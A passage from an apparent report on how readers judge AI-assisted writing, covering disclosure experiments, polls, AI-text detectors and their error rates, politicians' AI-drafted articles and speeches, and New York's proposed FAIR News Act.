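The middle column is the closest to the mother's letter, although its persuasive texts included a comment on a news article, a campaign speech and an apology. Perceived competence fell in all three columns. Nakano and colleagues write that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in persuasive and interpersonal writing, but this is true only in comparison with descriptive writing.

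Participants also formed an impression of the author before they learned about the AI, which is closer to finding out later than to reading a note attached to the letter. Answering the same questions twice may have encouraged them to change their answers.

### Why personal messages lose the most

The interpersonal texts were an email to a friend after a long silence, a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital. Such messages contain little information that the recipient needs. They matter mostly because they show that someone cared enough to write, and AI use casts doubt on that.

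Participants' comments support this explanation. For interpersonal texts, 22 comments mentioned a loss of warmth or sincerity and 29 said that AI was out of place, compared with 7 and 4 for descriptive texts. Doubts about the author's credibility or expertise appeared in 7 comments on interpersonal texts and 39 on descriptive ones. This difference probably explains why perceived competence fell least in personal writing, since few people judge a get-well letter by its author's expertise. One participant said of the hospital letter, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice."

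Even a small amount of AI could cause doubt. One participant who learned that AI had contributed 10% of an apology questioned whether it was sincere. But in general, reactions varied with the stated share of AI. Of the 103 comments that complained about a lack of effort or agency, 77 concerned texts labelled at least half AI. Another 183 comments described the AI use as appropriate, and 125 of those concerned texts labelled less than half AI.

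In another 132 comments, participants complained of mechanical or unnatural wording. Some may have noticed this on first reading, but the wording can't explain why their ratings fell afterwards.

### Readers who know more about AI

Participants also rated their own ability to use AI, recognise it and resist its influence. Those who rated themselves higher generally judged authors less harshly, especially when the stated share of AI text was high. Self-rated skill in using AI was associated with a smaller drop in authors' perceived competence, while self-rated skill in recognising it was associated with smaller drops in their perceived trustworthiness and likability.

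People who use chatbots may know that a writer can make many decisions about a text without typing it. But people who like AI may also rate themselves as good at using it, so the scores may partly measure enthusiasm. The study therefore can't show that teaching a school board about chatbots would soften its reaction. The kind of writing also had a larger effect than AI literacy, so even knowledgeable readers may object to an AI-written apology.

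### Legitimacy and the cost of exposure

In "The transparency dilemma" (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann similarly found that people consistently trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. They ran 13 experiments. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports over 5,000 participants, while Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, reports more than 3,000. Dibia adds that trust fell whether or not participants had already suspected AI use.

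Disclosure could help a writer, because people value openness. But *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* (OBHDP, 2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the experiments, notes that norms for AI use are still developing and that some uses may seem inappropriate. According to *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy, which roughly means that people see the practice as less proper. A board member could accept that the mother worked hard on her letter and still think that parents shouldn't use a chatbot to write to the board.

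If people trust writers less after disclosure mainly because AI use seems illegitimate, this trust penalty should shrink once they regard AI drafting as normal. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. Akpinar and colleagues note that trust fell less among people with positive views of AI, which fits the legitimacy explanation but doesn't prove it.

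Schilke and Reimann also say their findings suggest that being exposed later as having used AI erodes trust more than disclosing it at the start. This makes sense, because an exposed writer has both used AI and kept quiet about it. The consistent results are good evidence that disclosure tends to reduce trust, but they don't show how much trust a parent writing to a school board would lose.

### When disclosure makes little difference

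Findings from journalism research are more mixed. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (2026) reviewed 47 studies, 28 of which reported whether naming AI as the author affected credibility. Most of these found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances. The 15 studies that reported on trust had similar results, although several found that trust fell.

Counting studies this way gives a small study that missed an effect the same weight as a large one that found none, so it may understate the penalty. The penalty may also be smaller for news, because readers can judge a report by the newspaper's record, while the mother is asking the board to believe her about her own views. But the Japanese study found a loss of trust in authors even for descriptive texts, including a report on a natural disaster, so the type of text can't be the whole explanation.

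The wording of a disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that not every disclosure reduced trust. In an earlier US and UK study, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that a plain AI label made people more sceptical even of true headlines and ones written by humans, because readers assumed AI had written them entirely.

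If the mother wrote only "Written with AI", the board might likewise assume she had supplied nothing. She could instead write, "I gave a chatbot my notes, then corrected its draft." Nakano and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation and suggest that readers may be more sympathetic to someone who used AI to overcome a language barrier, but they didn't test either idea.

### Credit and blame for a personalized model

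Readers may also react differently if the model learned from the writer's own work. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, analysed answers from 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, a fictional blogger who wrote a post, skimmed it and published it. Robin wrote it either alone, with a standard model such as ChatGPT, or with a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

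The table shows how each kind of model changed the ratings compared with writing alone. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalized model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| US | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

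A programming error invalidated the Singapore results for writing alone. In Singapore, Robin received 17.6 points more credit with the personalized model than with the standard one. This difference was also significant in the UK and the US, but not in China.

Earp and colleagues conclude that Robin earned about as much credit for writing with a personalized model as for writing alone. But credit was lower with the model in all three countries where the two were compared, and each group had only about 70 to 100 people, so the study could have missed a modest penalty. The difference in China was close to statistically significant. The researchers also excluded many participants who failed a comprehension check, including 150 of the first 640 in the UK.

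The participants' reasons resemble the origin account. One participant from Singapore said the personalized post came from "Robin's own work", and others said it wouldn't exist without Robin's ideas. These participants assumed a lot, since a model can copy a person's style without keeping to her opinions.

Personalization didn't clearly reduce blame in any country. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalized model than the standard one, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for factors such as experience with AI. Many people seem to apply something like the answerability account when a text causes harm. An American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

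A writer who uses an ordinary chatbot can therefore lose credit for a good text and still be blamed for a bad one. The study took place between July and September 2023, when far fewer people had used such tools, and Robin's post gave information instead of an opinion. Crediting someone for useful information is also different from believing she means what she says.

### What readers expect to be told

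Large majorities of poll respondents say they want AI use disclosed in politics and journalism. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 73.7% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in May 2026 said campaigns should always have to disclose AI used to write, edit or generate their messages, while 3.5% said disclosure should never be required. In a February 2026 YouGov poll of 2,014 British adults, 91% wanted journalists to disclose AI use in opinion pieces written without a human editor, and 82% wanted disclosure even if an editor had been involved. The poll also found that 49% favoured disclosure when AI was used for proofreading.

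Verasight found that 44.7% of respondents would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign had used AI for materials such as websites and canvassing scripts, 11% would be more likely to, and 44.3% said it would make no difference. The reaction to speeches may be stronger. In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (2025), 71% of 5,023 US adults said they would like a candidate less after learning that AI had helped write a speech they liked.

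Frequent AI users are more accepting of political candidates who use it. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) reports that 41% of adults would be less likely to support a candidate who used AI for speeches, ads or posts, while 17% would be more likely. Among people who use AI every day, 43% would be more likely. The penalty for using AI could therefore weaken as daily use spreads, unless today's daily users already liked AI more than other people did before they started using it.

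Expectations about disclosure also depend on whether people imagine themselves as the reader or the writer. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 US adults to imagine themselves in one of these roles in a hypothetical case and say whether disclosure was necessary. The odds of a "yes" (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 79.7% lower among those in the writer's role than among those in the reader's.

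This figure applies when the writer gave the AI little direction. The paper's coefficients imply that, other factors being equal, writers' odds were only about 5% below readers' when the writer steered the AI towards a specific goal. Readers thought such steering made disclosure less necessary, while writers, if anything, thought it made disclosure more necessary. The disagreement is therefore greatest over texts in which the AI took the lead, where readers have the most reason to want to know about its role.

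Both groups were more likely to call disclosure necessary when the writer had used the AI's text with few changes, or could not have produced comparable work alone. The writer's effort made no significant difference. This is surprising given the complaints about laziness in the Japanese study, though readers can think less of a lazy writer without believing she has to disclose her use of AI. The cases involved applications, educational texts and entertainment, so the findings may not apply to a letter arguing for a policy.

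### The advantage of saying nothing

Readers who aren't told whether AI wrote a message may not suspect that it did. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 people in the US, as Molnar describes in *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*. Some participants were told nothing about the source, while others were told that it was human, that it was AI or that it could be either. According to PsyPost, those who were told nothing did not naturally become suspicious. Even those told that it could be either formed impressions much closer to those of participants who believed a human had written the messages.

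Röttger and colleagues found in a trust game that AI help can make a writer seem more trustworthy when readers don't know about it. Writers who disclose AI help therefore lose trust that they could often have kept by saying nothing.

A made-up example shows how strong this incentive could be. Take the trust the mother would earn by writing alone as zero. Suppose that using AI gains her 1 point if the board never finds out, costs her 2 points if she discloses it, and costs her 4 if she is exposed. If the probability of exposure is *p*, her expected result from staying silent is:

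(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*

Not disclosing AI use is a better choice than disclosing it when the probability of exposure, *p*, is below 60%, and a better choice than writing alone when *p* is below 20%. A harsher penalty for exposure changes little if exposure is rare. When *p* is 5%, the penalty would have to reach 59 points before disclosure became the better choice.

The calculation leaves out the mother's conscience, and the risk of exposure grows if she writes to the board often. The calculation also treats writing alone as an easy alternative. That is true for a parent who writes fluently, but one who struggles with English has to choose between sending a weaker letter, disclosing the AI's help and being penalized for it, and hiding that help.

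Many people seem to respond to these incentives. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports a survey in which most respondents also said that others shouldn't hide it. The survey's sampling method wasn't published, so the exact share isn't reliable.

Readers sometimes suspect undisclosed AI use, even when the writer didn't use AI. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with machine learning expertise to judge research abstracts. The participants couldn't reliably tell which abstracts involved a model, but their beliefs about whether one was involved still affected their ratings. Dibia found similar suspicion in 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews complained of AI authorship, but the share was higher for books about generative AI, at 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who didn't seem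 to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic prose. A writer with a formulaic style could therefore be penalized without having used AI.

### Strangers, colleagues and constituents

Most of these experiments used invented authors or imagined situations. Fang and colleagues defend the method because it lets researchers vary one detail at a time, which they can't do with people's real writing habits. But a participant who reads one text by a stranger has almost no other evidence about the author, so a disclosure can easily change their whole impression.

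A colleague who has worked with the mother for ten years already knows whether she is careful and honest, and might not care who drafted her memo, but a close friend might care much more. Molnar told PsyPost that leaving deeply personal communication to AI "may even feel like a betrayal". Experiments with strangers, who have no friendship with the writer, can't show which reaction is more common among people who know the writer, or whether an apology in person would repair the damage.

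Many voters are strongly loyal to a party. Someone who tells a pollster that they would like a candidate less for using AI may still vote for that candidate, because the alternative is a party they oppose.

In the experiments, researchers also decided who disclosed AI use and to whom. In ordinary life, people decide for themselves, and those who disclose may already have a reputation for candour or have used AI only a little. The school board has another reason to look past the disclosure, because it has to decide on a phone policy. Its members might trust the mother slightly less but still adopt her medical exception, and a rating of her trustworthiness would not measure that.

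## AI-drafted opinion articles and speeches by public figures

Public figures have an incentive to keep quiet about using a chatbot, but they publish enough for other people to check their writing for AI use. Journalists and researchers have run thousands of opinion articles, speeches and parliamentary documents through AI detectors, and some then asked the named authors how they had used AI.

### Opinion articles

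*New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (New York Focus, 2026) examined 54 opinion articles by elected officials that three New York news outlets had published since 1 May. The detector Pangram flagged 28 of them as containing AI text. When reporters contacted the officials behind those 28, nine confirmed that they or a co-author had used AI, in ten articles altogether. Five didn't know whether AI had been used, four denied it and nine didn't reply. None of the articles mentioned AI.

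The ten confirmed articles mean that at least about 19% of this group used AI. The true share could be well above the 52% that Pangram flagged, or somewhat below it, because the reporters didn't question the authors of the other 26 articles.

The officials described different kinds of help. Frank Morano, a city council member, used ChatGPT to "organize and refine" his ideas for an article on legalising shop cats, and said the positions were entirely his. An assembly member's office used AI to cut more than 800 words because the newspaper wanted a shorter piece. Staff for Adrienne Adams, a candidate for lieutenant governor, had AI compile and summarise her public comments and transcripts of internal interviews. Some officials said they didn't know whether AI was involved because too many people had worked on the text.

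Guest writers for national newspapers seem to use AI less than local politicians in New York. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reports that the news site Semafor checked 310 guest articles from one month in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Pangram labelled ten as AI, meaning it attributed at least 80% of the text to a machine, and found some AI text in another 40. Pangram therefore detected AI text in about one in six articles, compared with just over half in New York. Local politicians may rely on AI more because they have small staffs and a lot to write.

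*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an earlier audit that also used Pangram, covers 45,000 opinion pieces from the same three papers. The opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as the papers' news articles to contain AI text. According to the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, the rates were 4.5% for opinion pieces and 0.7% for news articles, and most of the flagged opinion pieces came from guests, not regular columnists. The university also reports a total of 219 flagged pieces, about 0.5% of 45,000, so the 4.5% probably describes a smaller and more recent part of the collection. Semafor's higher share may reflect growing use, but its sample left out regular columnists. One member of the audit team co-founded Pangram.

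### Speeches and documents in parliaments

In September 2026, The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* estimated that AI drafts one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. A minority of members account for much of the AI-drafted text. More than half of MPs barely use AI for speeches, while the AI detector Pangram flagged three-quarters of one MP's contributions over the previous year. Speeches by ministers and party leaders, who have better-resourced speechwriting teams, rarely seemed to be AI-written.

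Most of the heaviest users reacted with surprise or denial. The denials may be sincere, because an MP may not know how an aide wrote a speech. Two Labour MPs were more open. Steve Yemm said his office used AI tools to prepare speeches. Pangram had flagged one of his, in which he asked whether technology was serving society, as entirely AI-written. Sarah Hall called AI an assistant, not a substitute, and said each half hour it saved on a speech was another half hour for her constituents.

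Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, puts the corresponding figure for Canada's House of Commons at one-fifth of all words, about the same as in Australia. The Economist also writes that Pangram flags Canadian and Australian MPs' speeches at triple the British rate. One-fifth is only double the British figure of one-tenth, so the two comparisons may use different measures, such as words and whole speeches.

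Smith, a journalist who covers the Canadian parliament, thinks one-fifth may be too high, since many members read out formulaic talking points from their leaders' offices. But politicians did this before chatbots existed, and Pangram flagged very few parliamentary speeches from that period. Shared scripts could still raise the figure if one aide drafts talking points with a chatbot and a dozen members read them out, because the same AI text would be counted a dozen times.

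AI use also appears to be rising in the Welsh parliament, the Senedd. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) used the AI detector Pangram to check 300 extracts from speeches made there since ChatGPT's release, and it flagged 43 as containing AI text. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after the 2026 election. Some of the flagged extracts were ministers' prepared replies, so ministers don't avoid AI everywhere.

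Another widely reported figure, AI text in up to 15% of parliamentary documents in the UK and Sweden, comes from Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues' *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), which examined written statements to the UK Parliament and motions, or written proposals, by Swedish members. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) incorrectly describes these documents as speeches. The researchers avoided speeches because they needed realistic AI examples to train their detector, and models have trouble imitating the traces of spontaneous talk in transcripts.

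Suvanto and colleagues classified each document twice, once as a whole and once paragraph by paragraph. In the second test, they counted a document if at least one of its paragraphs was flagged.

| Period (UK / Sweden) | UK, whole text | UK, at least one paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, at least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 / 2021–22 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2025 / 2024–25 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
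| 2026, to April / 2025–26 | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The 15% is therefore the share of UK statements with at least one flagged paragraph, and these statements average about 12 paragraphs each. The first row predates ChatGPT, so all its flags are presumably mistakes. If the detector still makes mistakes at the same rate, roughly one in seven of the UK flags in the bottom row's paragraph count is false, which is too few to explain the rise.

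LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reports that the same research found AI use in 243 of 4,200 Westminster "speeches", or around 5%. This figure covers the whole period since 2021, including almost two years before ChatGPT, so it understates recent use. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports around 300 motions with AI-assisted content in the latest Swedish session. Suvanto and colleagues searched the British and Swedish texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no document that disclosed AI use.

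### How detectors work

Suvanto and colleagues cite experiments in which readers recognised AI text only 50–55% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Some developers can make a model leave a watermark, a hidden pattern in its word choices that a matching program can find. Without one, a detector has to rely on ordinary differences between human and machine writing.

The program that Suvanto and colleagues used is simple enough to follow by hand. For each country, they took 1,400 human-written documents from before 2022, had a model summarise them, and then had a model write a new document from each summary. The program counted how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words appeared in the human and AI texts, and gave it a starting weight:

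weight = (AI count − human count) / (AI count + human count)

If "constructive" appeared 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones, its starting weight would be (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. A word found only in human texts would start at −1. The program then adjusted the weights repeatedly to reduce its mistakes on the training texts.

The program adds up the weights of a text's words and word pairs, plus a constant, and classifies the text as AI-written if the total is zero or more. A machine-written sentence about working with partners "to uphold our values and interests" scored 13.6, although some of its words pointed towards a human writer. Because the result depends on many small weights, replacing a few suspicious words usually won't change it. For the paragraph counts, the researchers ignored totals close to zero, where the program was least reliable.

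Pangram instead uses AI models trained on very large collections of text. Such detectors may be more accurate, but their results are much harder to explain. Suvanto and colleagues chose a transparent method partly because a false accusation can damage someone's reputation.

### How often they are wrong

Pangram's makers say it very rarely flags human writing as AI. A spokesperson told Albergotti that this false positive rate was one in 10,000, and The Economist reports a newer claim of one in 24,000. The Economist also reports that researchers at the University of Chicago found an error rate close to zero on longer texts.

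Allen ran a small test with no connection to the company. He matched each of his 300 recent extracts with one from before ChatGPT, of similar length and from the same type of parliamentary business. Pangram flagged none of the older ones. If its true false positive rate on such texts were 1%, the chance of that result would be:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The test is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't confirm a rate of one in 24,000. That would require testing about 72,000 human texts with no errors.

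A false-positive rate of no more than 1% is low enough to support the main counts. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag at most about one of the 54 articles from New York and about three of the 310 from the national papers. But a 1% rate doesn't justify accusing a particular person, especially one with hundreds of speeches on record, because Pangram would probably flag a few of those wrongly.

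These checks also share the weakness of using old texts. People who read chatbot prose every day may pick up its habits. One MP who denied using AI told The Economist that he and his assistant had a running joke about AI-style phrases in "his writing style". If human writing has become more like chatbot prose, a detector could make more mistakes on a speech from 2026 than on one from 2019.

Short passages also give a detector less evidence, and checking many of them creates more opportunities for error. If each of 12 paragraphs had a 0.2% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag in the document would be about 2.4%. This helps explain why the paragraph test had many more false positives than the whole-document test.

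Detectors may also treat some writers unfairly. After Pangram classified a *Washington Post* article by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as entirely AI-written, Schnell pointed to evidence of bias against people who, like him, aren't native English speakers. He also told Albergotti that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, so his case doesn't settle whether the detector was biased. Second-language writers may be more likely both to get such help and to be falsely flagged, and a flag alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

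Much less is known about false negatives, the AI texts a detector misses. A writer can edit a draft until a detector no longer flags it, and none of the counts of articles and speeches includes a check for such texts. The counts may therefore be too low even if every flag is correct.

### Why a flag can't identify an opinion's owner

A detector estimates where the wording came from. It can't show what the named author told the model or what she believes. An article flagged as entirely AI-written might have started as a one-line request or as a long draft with every argument in place. The mother's letter would probably get the same result whether it said "must" or "should", although only one version states her view.

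A text that passes an AI detector isn't necessarily the named author's work. Pangram would correctly classify a speech as human-written if a press officer wrote all of it and the politician never read it. In a parliament where staff write most speeches, a detector mainly shows whether a person or an AI did the ghostwriting.

A familiar style doesn't show that a public figure wrote an article without AI. When Dorcey Applyrs, the mayor of Albany, submitted an article on the city's finances, the opinion editor at the *Times Union* didn't suspect AI. The editor told New York Focus that an early draft had contained punctuation errors and that the piece resembled four earlier submissions from Applyrs. Applyrs's office later acknowledged using AI to help write it. The AI may have changed little, or it may have imitated the mayor well. The same staff may also have worked on all five articles, in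 which case the style the editor recognised was the office's.

Finding out whose opinion a text states requires looking beyond it, at the author's notes, earlier statements or answers to questions. Four public controversies provide some of that evidence.

### Stanley Druckenmiller's bond market article

On 24 August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published an opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market. People then posted results from the AI detector Pangram online, including one that rated the text 100% AI-generated. When a reporter asked Druckenmiller about it, he said, "Of course I used AI," according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*.

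Druckenmiller denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He compared using AI to using a calculator for a maths problem and said he couldn't see why anyone cared: "My name is on the piece. It's my message." His defence is close to the endorsement account. He also repeated the message in an interview, which showed some willingness to answer for it.

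Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, called the article Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion" and said what mattered was whether it reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. The first of these conditions comes from the origin account. Gigot relied on the paper's long relationship with Druckenmiller, which is better evidence than any AI detector provides but isn't available for a stranger who submits an article. His policy covers the opinion pages. The newsroom, which he doesn't run, has a different policy, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026).

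A weakness of the calculator comparison is that a sum has one right answer, whereas a paragraph about the bond market can be written in many ways that don't all say the same thing. The article's line that a yield of 5.5% on 30-year bonds "isn't a crisis. It is an invoice" expresses a judgment about how worried readers should be. If the model suggested that line, it supplied some of the opinion as well as the wording. But Druckenmiller had the experience to decide whether he agreed, and nothing he said afterwards suggests he disagreed.

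Chris Roberts, who studies journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that AI use raises questions about how much time and thought went into a piece. The economist Claudia Sahm joked approvingly, in a post quoted by Axios, that Druckenmiller hadn't even wasted his time writing up why Bessent was wrong. Druckenmiller's readers didn't need evidence of effort, because they cared about his judgment of markets and already knew his record, whereas a school board has no such record for the mother.

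Other critics accepted the comparison with human ghostwriters but still had objections. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) points out that junior staff and public relations firms have long written prominent people's articles without disclosure, but argues that newspapers should disclose substantial AI use. In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, Kennedy extends his criticism to human ghostwriting. He recalls that *The New York Times* created its page of outside opinion to give members of the community a voice, and complains that the voice is often not the named author's.

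The economist Ricardo Hausmann got a much worse reception the same month. The *Financial Times* said in a note added to his column that AI had condensed a longer draft before he submitted it, which broke the paper's rules. By that account, he had already written out his full argument. Neither newspaper suggested that its author's article misstated his views. The different outcomes reflect the papers' rules and perhaps the two men's reputations, and don't show which article was more truly its author's own.

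### Bill Oliver's speech

On 9 June 2026, Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature, spoke against a bill to create a consumer advocate for the energy sector. After saying that public confidence in the office mattered, he continued, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section". He then read out an explanation that the new version sounded like a legislative speech and not a series of short points. Global News' *Video of New Brunswick politician’s apparent AI use goes viral* mentions two similar slips. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* gives the location of the roughly 34-minute speech in the official recording.

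The session continued without any reaction to the lines, and the clip spread only weeks later. Oliver then said that AI prompts had been left in when he printed the final version, but that "the sentiment of my speech was certainly mine", according to IBTimes UK's *Viral Canadian Politician Who Read AI Slop in Speech Apologises*. The lines he read weren't strictly prompts. They look like a chatbot's introductions to its own rewrites, which suggests that someone had given it notes or short points to expand.

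His critics mostly faulted him rather than the AI. NDTV's *Canadian Politician Reads AI Prompt During His Speech, Receives Flak Online* (2026) quotes a commenter who wrote that the real problem was that he hadn't read his own speech before delivering it. Others thought an elected member should do his own thinking. TimesLIVE's *Canadian politician goes viral after ‘reading ChatGPT prompt’ during speech* (2026) quotes a man who asked why a politician who relied on AI to that degree was there at all. Another compared chatbots to the encyclopaedias of his youth and said users needed to learn to use them properly, which defends using AI for speeches but not failing to check one.

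The slip is good evidence that Oliver wasn't following his own words closely. He was only the animator of at least those sentences. Unlike Warren Harding, who disowned his speech partway through, Oliver noticed nothing, so his silence about the rest of the text can't count as agreement with it.

But the slip doesn't show that the speech misstated his position. He may have written the points himself, or read an earlier draft carefully and then picked up the wrong printout. His claim about "sentiment" could be entirely true on the origin account, but on the endorsement account it is true only of the passages he had read and accepted at some stage. His original notes and his answers to detailed questions about the bill would help settle this, but a detector wouldn't.

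### The prime minister's aide

In November 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to British prime minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT to work on a speech for the Welsh Labour conference. The aide had asked for feedback on a draft, and the chatbot suggested ways to make it "a little more emotive", according to LBC's *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*. The *Mail on Sunday* published the photograph.

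Burnham's office replied that he writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had sought feedback on a finished draft. The Straits Times' *PM's speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government* cites the Press Association as reporting that the speech did not include ChatGPT's suggestions. Lee Anderson, chairman of Reform UK, said the episode had exposed "AI Andy's man-of-the-people act" as a sham.

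The text on the screen makes the government's account harder to assess. The chatbot had written that it preferred the second of two passages because that passage moved from the miners to their families and then to the wider community. Enikos' *Σάλος στη Βρετανία*, a Greek report that draws on the *Mail*'s story, says the second passage described working men's clubs, choirs and other social infrastructure that Britain had lost. Burnham's speech mentioned all of these.

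This overlap could mean that he used the chatbot's words after all, that the aide wrote both passages and the chatbot only picked one, or that the passage was already in the draft and stayed there regardless of the chatbot's response. If the chatbot only picked the passage, it would have influenced the speech's emphasis without adding a word. The Economist had found no material AI input in Burnham's speeches two months earlier, but its analysis, like any detector, would have missed this kind of help.

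The dispute also shows that people now take human speechwriters for granted. The phrase "most of his own speeches" implies that other people write the rest, and an aide was visibly working on this one. Anderson attacked the machine's part in it much more than the aide's. Yet an aide who thinks the loss of the mines was sad but necessary could change the meaning of such a speech at least as much as a chatbot that prefers one passage to another. Burnham's authorship depends on whether he knew what the passage said about the 1980s and believed it. The photograph has no bearing on that, and his many earlier speeches on similar subjects would be better evidence.

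### Vanderbilt's condolence email

In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about the shooting. The office urged them to look after one another and build an inclusive community, and noted at the end that the email paraphrased text from ChatGPT. Students objected, and the Vanderbilt Hustler, the student newspaper, reported the story. One of the administrators who had signed the email apologised the next day.

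This is the only one of the four cases in which the text disclosed the use of AI from the start. Students found out from the disclosure, and it didn't protect the senders from criticism. One student saw a bitter irony in having a computer write about togetherness. The apology defended the email's message of inclusivity but accepted that using ChatGPT to respond to a tragedy went against the college's values.

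Hardly anyone accused the email of misstating the administrators' opinions, since the students already assumed that the college regretted the deaths. The email could have shown that somebody there had stopped to think about them, but its last line gave students reason to doubt this. A defender could say that the administrators believed every word, and that universities have always sent rather similar messages after tragedies, often from a communications office. Both points may be true, and they would be a good answer to a charge of misstated opinion, but they don't address the students' doubt.

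Druckenmiller's defence, "It's my message", therefore works much better for an argument about bonds than for a condolence. That fits the heavier penalty Nakano and colleagues found for personal messages. But in a poll for The Economist, British voters disliked AI in politicians' speeches more than in any other political writing, including condolence notes to constituents. They may see speaking in Parliament as the work they elect someone to do, and a condolence note as a courtesy that staff have always handled. Constituents who had actually received an AI-written condolence note might answer differently.

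## Disclosure rules and the arguments over them

Vanderbilt's administrators had no legal duty to mention ChatGPT in their condolence email, and most people who send AI-drafted text under their own names still have none. The disclosure rules lawmakers and editors have written so far apply mainly to publishers and the people who write for them.

### New York's FAIR News Act

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any news media content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. News media includes newspapers, websites and newsletters, so the bill appears to cover guest opinion articles as well as reporters' stories.

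The bill doesn't define "substantially". When staff for Adrienne Adams had AI compile and summarise her comments for an opinion article, AI probably composed a substantial part of it. The assembly member's office that used AI to shorten an article could argue that a person had composed the remaining text. According to Farmington Voice, the Albany mayor's office used AI to "synthesize and proofread" content, which might or might not count as substantially composing it.

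The bill also exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright can protect a person's own expression in a work made with AI, but that writing a prompt is generally not enough. So an article generated from a one-line request would need a label, while a model's rewrite of someone's full draft might not. A few original paragraphs might exempt a mostly machine-written article, since the bill doesn't specify how much of the content has to be eligible. Publishers would have a reason to claim the exemption, because labelling an article would mean admitting that competitors may be free to copy it.

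The state attorney general could ask a court to stop violations without having to prove that anyone was harmed. The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The wording leaves it unclear whether the publisher, the guest writer or both would have to add the label.

The FAIR News Act's Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, said the bill would protect trust in reporting, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The bill's findings concern false content, plagiarism and newsroom jobs, and don't mention whether an opinion article states its author's opinion. Earlier versions would also have protected jobs and journalists' sources, but Ethics and Journalism's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* reports that lawmakers kept only the labelling duty.

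The bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in late August, and her decision on it remains unconfirmed. In November she acted on a batch of 61 bills and vetoed 21 of them, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026). One of the vetoed bills, which is easy to confuse with the FAIR News Act, would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) quotes her objection to that bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and reports her concern that it might violate free-speech protections.

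The FAIR News Act covers only news media, but it would also force publishers to print a notice, so it could face a similar constitutional challenge. If Hochul signed it on the last day of 2026, it would take effect on 1 March 2027.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

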